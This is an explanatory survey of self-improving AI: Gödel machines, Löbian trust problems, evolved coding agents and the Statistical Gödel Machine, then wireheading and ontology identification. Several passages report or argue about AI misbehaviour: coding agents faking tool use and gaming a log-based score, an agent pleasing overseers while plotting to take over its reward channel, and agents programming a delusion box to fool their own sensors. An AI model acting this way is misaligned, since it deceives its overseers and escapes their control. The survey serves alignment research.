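1. The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each can read the machine's memory, write a candidate replacement program (the *switchprog*) and build a proof line by line. The instructions for adding a line allow only axioms, valid deductions and facts read directly from memory.
2. When a technique asks for a check, the machine looks at whether the last line is a *target theorem*. This states that setting one particular bit, the *switchbit*, to 1 at time *t*₁ will give more utility than leaving it at 0:

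$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

3. If there is still time before *t*₁, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits for *t*₁ to pass and hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

In the formula, *s* is the complete state of the machine, *Env* is the state of the environment, and ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". If the bit stays at 0, the machine continues as before and keeps looking for other rewrites. The value of waiting therefore includes everything the searcher would find later.

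Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It finds a replacement that takes ten steps to install and then earns 2 per step, but has no proof searcher. Switching is worth 990 × 2 = 1,980, and carrying on unchanged is worth 1,000. But suppose the old program, if left running, would find a second replacement after 50 steps that also takes ten steps to install and then earns 3 per step. Waiting is then worth 50 + 940 × 3 = 2,870. The target theorem for the first replacement is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and will not switch.

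In Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, a rewrite is optimal if starting it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's name suggests, because it compares a rewrite only with what this searcher could find from these axioms in the time left. A machine whose axioms are too weak to prove any target theorem never rewrites itself, so the Global Optimality Theorem is trivially true of it. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent. Strictly, they need to be true, since a consistent system can still prove false statements.

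Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its goal only if it proves that the change is better by its present goal, much like the realistic agent in Everitt's theorem. It could spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware if it could prove that this would serve its goal better overall. In an environment that rewards endless repetition of one action, it may delete its own proof searcher, and Schmidhuber accepts this. AIXI*tl* also relies on proofs, but it cannot change the proof checker Hutter wrote, so it can never eliminate its enormous set-up time.

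### Why nobody has built one

One difficulty is the time it takes to find a proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that shrinks with the technique's length. Suppose the language has 16 instructions and a technique of ten instructions would produce the needed proof in 1,000 steps. The technique gets 16⁻¹⁰ of the time, or about a trillionth, so the search may take about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, which is 26 days at a billion steps per second. If the technique has 20 instructions and still needs 1,000 steps, the search may take 78 billion years. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher has the best possible order of complexity, but this ignores constant factors such as the trillion in the first example. A rewrite could reduce that factor, but the machine must use the initial searcher to find its first proof.

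A more serious difficulty is that there may be no proof to find. Some target theorems are easy to prove. If an environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever, a short proof may show that the machine should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. The benefit of most changes to a modern system is harder to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code with the help of a language model. The tool might help, or it might confuse the model, depending on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to deduce which will happen. The paper concludes that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions.

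Uncertainty itself does not rule out proof, because the axioms can include probabilities. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical problem is getting a good enough model of a complex learning system and then proving something about it. Schmidhuber answers worries about unprovable improvements by saying that humans cannot do much about them either. This is unconvincing, because engineers constantly test and then adopt changes whose value they cannot prove.

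### Trusting a successor's proofs

Even with unlimited time, a machine that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs. An agent cannot predict every action of a smarter successor, or it would already be as smart, so it has to approve the design on general grounds. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle, and calls reasoning about smarter successors Vingean reflection. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be, but would not take the extra minute if they were going to be about how to lose. A tiling agent, named for the way tiles repeat on a floor, builds successors very similar to itself, which do the same in turn.

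Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine a simple agent of this kind. They use a version of Orseau and Ring's model, so the agent cannot take for granted, as AIXI does, that its future versions will act well. The agent has three parts:

- A *fallback* policy gives a default action for every observation. "Do nothing" is one candidate, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world.
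- A *suggester*, which may be very clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes a different action. It must attach a proof, in a formal theory *T*, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.
- A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

If everything that *T* proves is true, this agent never does worse than its fallback. For example, if the fallback is worth 0.5, the suggester may get an action worth 0.9 approved, but not one worth 0.1, because no valid proof exists for it.

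Now let the suggested action be a rewrite. It replaces the agent with another one of the same design, which has its own suggester and fallback and checks proofs in a theory *T′*. To approve the rewrite, *T* has to prove that it is at least as good as the old fallback. The proof would go like this:

1. If the new agent simply followed its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback. This takes into account the chance that the machine breaks down and does not run the new program.
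2. The new agent either follows its fallback or has a proof in *T′* that its chosen action is at least as good.
3. If *T′* proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
4. The new agent therefore does at least as well as its own fallback, and so at least as well as the old one.

Step 1 is an assumption about the particular world and rewrite. Step 2 follows from reading the new agent's code. Step 3 requires the old agent to trust its successor's reasoning. The designers took the same step when they approved the original agent, because they believed that the theorems of *T* are true.

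### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The natural choice is to let the successor use the same theory, so that *T* = *T′*. Step 3 is then a claim in *T* about *T* itself. Stated for all claims, it includes the case "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to saying that *T* never proves a contradiction. A theory that includes step 3 about itself therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that can express arithmetic can do this, so the theory must be inconsistent, which means it proves every statement.

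Löb's theorem, which also lies behind the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, gives a stronger result for single statements. If *T* can prove step 3 for a particular statement, it can prove the statement itself. In a chemical plant, for example, the new fallback might be to close a valve, worth 0.5, while another available action is to blow up the plant, worth 0. A theory with step 3 for the statement "every action is at least as good as the new fallback" proves that blowing up the plant is at least as good as closing the valve, and the verifier accepts the proof.

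If the agent instead uses a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it cannot prove step 3 about itself, so it cannot approve a successor of its own design even when the rewrite is obviously safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013 called this the Löbian obstacle.

### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust can also cause a failure that takes very little logic to show. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. In Fallenstein and Soares's account, the agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits.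 It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

In the suggester-verifier setup, the fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth as much as the agent's next decision. An agent that trusts its successor's proofs can prove that this is at least 1, so its verifier approves waiting every time. An agent using ZFC cannot prove this, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the agent from the paradox, and any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

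The example depends on the agent's indifference to delay. If each step of waiting reduced the value of the button by 10%, waiting would be worth at most 0.9, and the informal argument would fail. A deadline would also help, but the agent might still put off tasks whose timing does not matter. And a theory that proves its own consistency would still be inconsistent, whatever the agent wanted.

### Seven rewrites, or indefinitely many

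Since an agent cannot fully trust its own theory, it could pass control to a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite by this argument. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but each successor could still prove less than its predecessor.

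Fallenstein found a better sequence of theories in 2013. It is infinite, every theory in it proves only true statements, and each theory can trust the *next* one. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor using *T*₈, and so on, so the agents never run out of theories. But the trust covers only statements of the form "for every number *n*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can settle each case. An example is "for every *n*, the AI does not destroy the world in the first *n* steps". If such a statement is false, some finite calculation will show it. The trust does not cover the statement that the procrastinating agent relied on, that somebody will press the button *at some time*, because no finite wait can disprove it.

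It is less obvious how to put a comparison of two plans' total reward over an endless future in this form. Fallenstein and Soares use discounting, which makes the total weight of all steps finite. Their condition is that for every pair of times *m* and *n*, the new plan's reward up to *m*, plus the most that any plan could earn after *m*, is at least the old plan's reward up to *n*. Suppose the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that at most 1/8 is still available after three steps. If the new plan has earned 0.80 by then and the old plan earns 0.95 in its first ten steps, the new plan can reach at most 0.925, so the claim that it is at least as good is false. The method works only if the weights and the expected reward at each step are computable, which is a demanding requirement for a model of the real world.

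Fallenstein and Soares could not extend their result to the Gödel machine, which compares every rewrite with continuing to act on its own proofs. Because the machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, it cannot rule out that, if it continued, a false proof would happen to lead it to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than continuing. Schmidhuber had written that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later self-modifications. That is right if the machine finds such a proof, but Fallenstein and Soares give a reason to think it usually will not. A rewrite like the lever-presser seems to avoid the problem, because it provably earns the most that any program could.

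### Whether the trouble depends on proof

One objection to all this is that real systems do not decide what to do by proving theorems. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, and MIRI's announcement concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But a program's source code is a mathematical object, so Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to use some kind of formal logic when it needs to be very confident about a property of its next version.

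They also argue that formal proof is not the only source of the trouble. The agent with the button can keep putting off pressing it if it trusts its successor's reasoning enough, whatever form that reasoning takes. Their best evidence is a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed in 2013, which uses probabilities instead of proofs to try to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein showed that this system runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

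Some evidence points the other way. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The two sides are compatible, because removing the obstacle does not by itself avoid the paradox. Probabilities may let an agent approve its successor without ensuring that the approval is wise.

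A reader of *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling agents, suggests avoiding the problem by working on systems with a "fixed meta level", in which the learning procedure stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very capable. The systems that use tests mostly do something similar, because the program that marks the tests stays fixed. They never have to decide whether to trust a successor's judgement of its own successors.

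If an agent accepts rewrites without certainty that they are safe, its risk of making a serious mistake grows with the number of rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in 1,000 rewrites is 63%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to solve programming tasks. Rewriting the agent is itself a programming task, so they assume that an agent which gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. The initial agent has two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit whole files. Each round goes as follows:

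1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. It gives the parent the logs of its attempts at the benchmark, and the parent proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent edits its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more, up to 200 in all.
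5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The agent can change its tools, its instructions to the language model and the order in which it works. The language model, the archive and the rule for picking parents stay fixed.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the sort a human engineer might make. The agent learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

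Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions, and the full version did better than both. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agent did not improve the process of changing it, and progress soon slowed. The second had no archive, and each agent built only on the latest one, so a bad change was hard to recover from. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule of accepting only improvements would have rejected them.

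The best agent also outperformed the initial agent when both used other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the initial agent's 20.0%. These tests are good evidence that the agents did not just adapt to one set of tasks, but they provide little evidence about abilities other than coding.

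### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score may still produce weak descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, introduced in 2025, therefore rates a possible parent by the results of its whole *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 12 of its 20 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 80, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 52 of 80. A itself scored higher, 60% against 40%, but its clade solved 32 of 100 tasks and B's solved 60, so the system will usually build on B.

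It does not always pick the better clade, because the evidence may be misleading. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the rule. For each agent, the system draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C),\ \kappa(1+n_f^C)\big)$$

and the system extends the agent with the highest draw. Here *n* with the subscript *s* counts the clade's successes, *n* with the subscript *f* counts its failures, and κ controls how much the draws vary. A clade with few results has widely scattered draws, so it gets a chance now and then.

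According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true long-run productivity of every clade could, under certain assumptions, simulate Schmidhuber's ideal, the Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate this productivity from the descendants it has produced so far. The theorem gives a reason to look at descendants, but it does not guarantee that any particular choice is right.

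The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues keeps this search rule and gives the agent more evidence when it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt. This one can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt beside an unrelated agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts of the program, one of which is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in four. If another failed task has the same fault and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help in an idealised model of this kind, but the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound, so the evidence that they help in practice comes from benchmarks. With the language model fixed as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the agent's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same agent code scored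 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Other successors make more of the system editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite this procedure too. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent and uses the reviewer's assessment as an extra signal before the full test. This moves part of the judging inside the system, which partly reopens the question of whether to trust the judge.

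### What the scores are worth

Scores from different systems are hard to compare because the language models and test problems vary. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% (34 of 60) for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% (47 of 60) for the Mendel Gödel Machine on the same problems from SWE-bench Verified, but the two systems used different language models. The earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17% to 53% on a random selection of problems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used a selection that grew with the agent's score.

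Picking the highest-scoring of many agents also exaggerates its ability, because its score is partly luck. Zhang and colleagues' best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full set. The initial agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier, and most of the difference is likely to be luck or adaptation to those tasks.

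The benchmark also has faults. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its problems were solvable, but they thought language models had probably seen the problems in training. OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, concluded in a February 2026 audit that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems, and of the 138 audited problems, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The rise from 20% to 50% still stands because the language model was the same before and after. But the search was guided by these tests, so it partly selected for whatever the faulty ones accept.

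An agent can also game a test. Zhang and colleagues ran their system with a different aim, to stop the language model from pretending to use tools. In long sessions the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as plain text, including passed tests that it had never run. To measure this, they marked the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and scored each agent from the log. An agent can raise such a score by changing its log instead of its behaviour. They found that some agents optimised the score without solving the problem, and that this happened more often when the agents could see the checking code, so they hid it. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour, and ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits. AIDE², another 2026 system, takes a similar precaution by keeping a rewrite only after an evaluation that the agent cannot see.

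### Tests with an error budget

None of these systems limits the chance of accepting a change that is useless or harmful. Wu and colleagues add such a limit. Their Statistical Gödel Machine compares a candidate with the present version on fresh data and adopts it only if it passes a statistical test. If each test had a 5% chance of passing a worthless candidate, then after 40 worthless candidates the chance of at least one mistake would be 87%. To prevent this, each test in the sequence is stricter than the one before. With a total budget of δ, the permitted error at the *k*th attempt is

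$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

For δ = 0.05 this is 0.025 at the first attempt, 0.0083 at the second and 0.00045 at the tenth. The sum never exceeds 0.05, however many attempts there are, so the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. Because the proof only adds up the error chances, the attempts need not be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

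Such strictness requires many comparisons. With the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 236,000 are enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of one percentage point at the first attempt, and about 260 are enough for an improvement of 30 points. Better tests need fewer, but a benchmark of 60 or 200 tasks still cannot certify small gains. Improvements are harder to detect at later attempts because the allowed error level is lower. In one of their calculations, with at most 512 observations, the chance of detecting a modest gain was 29% at an error level of 5% and under 5% at the level allowed for the tenth attempt.

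Their experiments show when the full method is worth the extra evaluations. One task was to choose settings for a numerical integration method, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A quick check on eight examples accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The full method accepted none and solved slightly more problems by the end, 77.7% against 75.8%, but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test at each step, with no shared budget, also made no mistakes and needed fewer evaluations than the full method. On a stricter version of the task, even the quick check made no mistakes. In simulations with a mix of good and bad changes, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from almost 4% to 0.2% or less. However, nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes.

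They also trained an image classifier in two rounds. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development but gained nothing on fresh data, so the system kept the version it had. The procedure ran from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to check its error rate.

The budget can also halt self-improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of changes the system ever adopts is finite. This resembles the chain that starts from *T*₇, where each rewrite uses up some of the trust. The system can avoid this limit by gathering stronger evidence at later attempts, which takes more resources each time.

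Wu and colleagues describe two later systems, both from 2026, that build on these ideas. SEA puts the error budget inside a larger agent but does not prove that the combination is safe when the agent's changes alter the data it is tested on. Safe Harness gives guarantees for runs of limited length and separates failures to propose good changes from failures to certify them.

### The guarantee that testing gives up

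The table sets out how far each system can rewrite itself.

| System | Can rewrite | Stays fixed | Requirement for a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | nearly all its software, including the proof searcher | hardware | proof that it is better than waiting |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools, instructions and workflow | language model, benchmark, choice of parents | the new agent runs and can edit code |
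| Huxley-Gödel and Mendel Gödel Machines | the agent's code | benchmark, search rule | no proof; clade scores decide which agents to extend |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | the model, training procedure or task code under test | the evaluator, its data and the error budget | a statistical test |

The Gödel machine's target theorem covers the machine's whole future, including every later rewrite, but none of the tests cover that much. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives have no guarantee for any single change, only the experimental finding that the search as a whole has produced better coders. The Statistical Gödel Machine has a guarantee, but only for the average score on one chosen measure under fixed conditions. Wu and colleagues note that it does not limit the damage from rare disasters. The successor in the earlier example fails only when a warning light comes on, which happens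 one time in a thousand. In 200 independent tests, there is an 82% chance that the light never comes on. Even if it comes on once, a good average on the other 199 tests can hide the failure.

The statistical guarantee also does not cover changes the system makes to its own evaluator. The old tests would not justify such a change, so the system would need a separate argument that the new evaluator is sound. As in step 3, that argument would have to show that a successor's judgements deserve trust.

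## Tying formal goals and limits to physical things

A successor can pass every proof and test and still pursue the wrong thing, because its goal is written in mathematics and may not match what its designers want to happen in the world. Limits on its behaviour have a similar weakness. A proof that a program never writes to a certain part of memory applies to a mathematical description of a computer, and the physical computer may behave differently.

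### Goals stated over observations

AIXI's goal is to collect numbers that arrive through its input. Soares shows how such goals fail, using the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces. Suppose, using invented figures, that making a room full of people happy takes 100 hours of work, while fixing a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens takes one. Both fill the picture with smiles, so the agent chooses the photograph. If its designers added microphones and heat sensors until a convincing fake took 50 hours, the agent would still choose the fake. It pursues the real goal only when that is the easiest way to produce the right readings, a condition Soares considers almost impossible to guarantee.

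People could hand out the reward themselves and withhold it whenever they catch the agent interfering with the camera. This works as long as they can catch it. Once the agent learns that people control its reward, its best plan may be to keep them satisfied while it looks for a way to take over permanently. The argument applies to very capable agents, since a weak one might never think of the photograph. But the Legg-Hutter score counts only the reward an agent receives, so a very high score partly reflects skill at taking over the reward channel.

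### Which agents use the delusion box

Ring and Orseau put this argument into AIXI's framework with their delusion box. They first studied it with agents whose code nothing can change. The box sits between the world and the agent, and the agent supplies the program that runs in it:

$$o_t=d(a_t,\,o^e_t)$$

Here *oᵉₜ* is what the world sends at step *t*, *d* is the agent's program for the box, and *oₜ* is what the agent observes. At first *d* passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but learns about it by exploring.

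Suppose a reward-seeking agent assigns probability *P* to the box existing and expects an average reward of *r* per step without using it. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever, it can expect at least *P*. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if a world without a box always gives a reward of 1. Programming the box is therefore the better choice once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For an agent that expects 0.7 without using the box, this threshold is about 77%, and further exploration can raise *P* as close to 1 as necessary.

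| Agent | Uses the box? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | yes | once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*) |
| Goal-seeking | yes | once *P* exceeds 1/128, if the fake takes 3 steps and the real goal takes 10 |
| Prediction-seeking | yes | once it thinks a box more likely than not |
| Knowledge-seeking | not consistently | its own program's output cannot tell it about the world behind the box |

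The goal-seeking agent has such a low threshold because its utility halves with each step of delay, so finishing seven steps earlier multiplies the value by 128. Ring and Orseau's claim about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

A Gödel machine whose utility depends on its observations could switch the box on despite its proof requirement, because a proof that the box yields more utility would meet that requirement.

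### Utility defined over the learned model

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box only because its only goal is information. Hibbard wanted a method that also worked for goals people might want a machine to have. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposed defining the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He compared this to his concern for his dogs. When he cannot see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief.

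In symbols, if *q* is the model that the agent has learned and *h* is its history of actions and observations, then

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

where *z* is one possible history of the hidden states inside the model. The agent rates each hidden history and weights it by how probable its observations make it.

An example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* amounts to guessing the state of a lamp. Every fourth step the lamp switches on or off at random, and otherwise it stays the same. The agent scores 1 for each correct guess of the lamp's next state, and it can replace its view of the lamp with any picture. If it keeps watching, it always guesses right on three steps in four and is right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it replaces its view permanently, it loses track of the lamp and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking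 agent would replace the view and be right every time, because its goal is to predict the picture it sees.

The agent can learn for itself that the lamp and the picture are different things. If it replaces the picture for a step or two and then stops, the old state usually returns, so something other than the picture must have stored it.

This argument holds only if the agent cannot fully predict the world. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model could track the lamp without observing it and would have no reason to keep looking. Hibbard replies that our universe is not like that. He also accepts that errors in the model become errors in the goal. For example, an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

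*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about utility functions that depend only on the inner state of the world, and identifies another way for an agent to cheat. An agent that learns its utility function from evidence might steer the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that is supposed to satisfy human preferences might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug, which people would find worse than a photograph in front of a camera.

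They still regard the change of goal as an advance. A reward-seeking agent can find a way around one safeguard after another. An agent that instead uses its current utility function to evaluate the predicted results of each plan has no motive to do so, for the same reason that a realistic agent keeps its goal. The remaining problem is writing a utility function that refers to the right thing.

In Hibbard's method, the designers write a specification such as "John Smith is healthy", and a procedure searches the learned model for whatever matches it. Hibbard notes that there may be no match, or several. He expects designers to know enough about the world to write specifications that work, but he demonstrates this only in worlds with three hidden on-off variables.

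### Finding diamond inside a model

Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of locating a goal's objects inside a model. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. To avoid questions of moral philosophy, he imagines a machine that should make as much diamond as possible. Its score is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

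Suppose first that the machine's model is a list of atoms, with the element, position and bonds of each. The machine can then compute the score by counting, although the definition already includes things that nobody would call diamond. Each molecule of neopentane, which boils at about 10°C, adds one to the score because its central carbon atom is bound to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose next that the machine learns quantum mechanics and replaces its model. The new model assigns an amplitude, from which one can calculate a probability, to every arrangement of electrons and nuclei. It contains no list of bonds, and because all electrons are identical, none of them belongs to a particular atom. To recover the old score, someone has to supply rules such as these:

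1. A carbon atom is wherever there is a nucleus with six protons.
2. Two carbon atoms are bound if their nuclei are less than 0.17 nanometres apart. In diamond the distance is about 0.154.
3. If the state is a mixture of several arrangements, count the diamond in each one and weight it by its probability.

These rules give the right answer for an ordinary gem, and they give graphite a score of zero because each of its atoms has only three close neighbours. A molecule called [1.1.1]propellane is a problem for them. Its two central carbon atoms are about 0.16 nanometres apart, and chemists have long disagreed about whether they are bonded and, if so, how. Rule 2 adds two to the score for each molecule, but a rule that requires a build-up of electrons between the nuclei may add nothing.

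People who buy diamonds never need to settle exactly what counts as diamond, but a machine that maximises the score does, because it compares every way of raising the score and chooses the easiest. If a borderline substance counts towards the score and is easier to make than diamond, the machine will make that instead.

To use the rules, we must also be able to interpret the model. AIXI's hypotheses are unlabelled programs, and a short program might store a gem as "two grams of diamond" without representing any atoms. Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expects the match to be convoluted and full of edge cases.

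Goals could be easier to tie to physical things if they weren't stated in terms of fundamental physics. Demski and Garrabrant point out that everything people value exists in high-level models, alongside tables and chairs, which is why people could keep their values when physicists replaced classical atoms with quantum mechanics. A goal about gems would survive that change better than a goal about bonds. But the machine would then need several models of the same world at different levels of detail and a reliable way to translate between them. There is no good general theory of how to do that. Demski and Garrabrant also ask what would happen to values if the high-level model changed radically.

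### Carrying a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the best-known attempt at an automatic translation. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model in which its goal is no longer well defined. AIXI never faces one, because its rewards look the same whichever model it believes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfying because the reward is only a proxy for what the designers care about.

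His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *Tˣ* gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looks for a map φ that turns every state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map, ψ, that goes from the old model to the new. A new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them for that new state.

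Good maps should let either model stand in for the other. For example, we can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. The search minimises the total error of such predictions in both directions, along with the errors in predicted sensor readings:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

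The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found the following map as its best result:

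| New square | Old square it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal carries over as most people would expect. The right-hand end of the longer corridor has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0.

This is an easy case because the right-hand end has its own sensor reading. The designers could have avoided the crisis by stating the goal as "see the right end". If the goal had been to stand on the second of the four squares, the same map would give the new squares utilities of 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Whether 0.5 is the right utility for the middle square depends on why anyone wanted the agent on the second square, and neither model contains that information.

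De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models. A world of 300 on-off switches has about 10⁹⁰ states, and each table needs an entry for every pair of them. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous, as they are in quantum mechanics. For practical use, he suggests that programmers avoid the crisis by defining a family of possible models and translating the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. This works only if the better model belongs to the family, which is the realizability assumption again.

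### Ontology identification in 2025 and 2026

Soares considered the problem open in 2015, and it still is, although recent work has shown more precisely when a translation must exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever hidden variables he uses.

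They divide the observations into at least two parts and assume that each agent's hidden variables account for everything the parts have in common. Alice then has her guarantee exactly when her variable can also be worked out from any single part. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is a gas at a steady temperature, divided into well-separated chunks. We can work out the temperature from any chunk, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the other chunks from that chunk's details.

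The guarantee holds because Bob's hidden variable must carry everything the chunks share, including the temperature. The reverse also holds. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his hidden variable, so Alice can be certain of a translation only if her variable can be computed from each chunk alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

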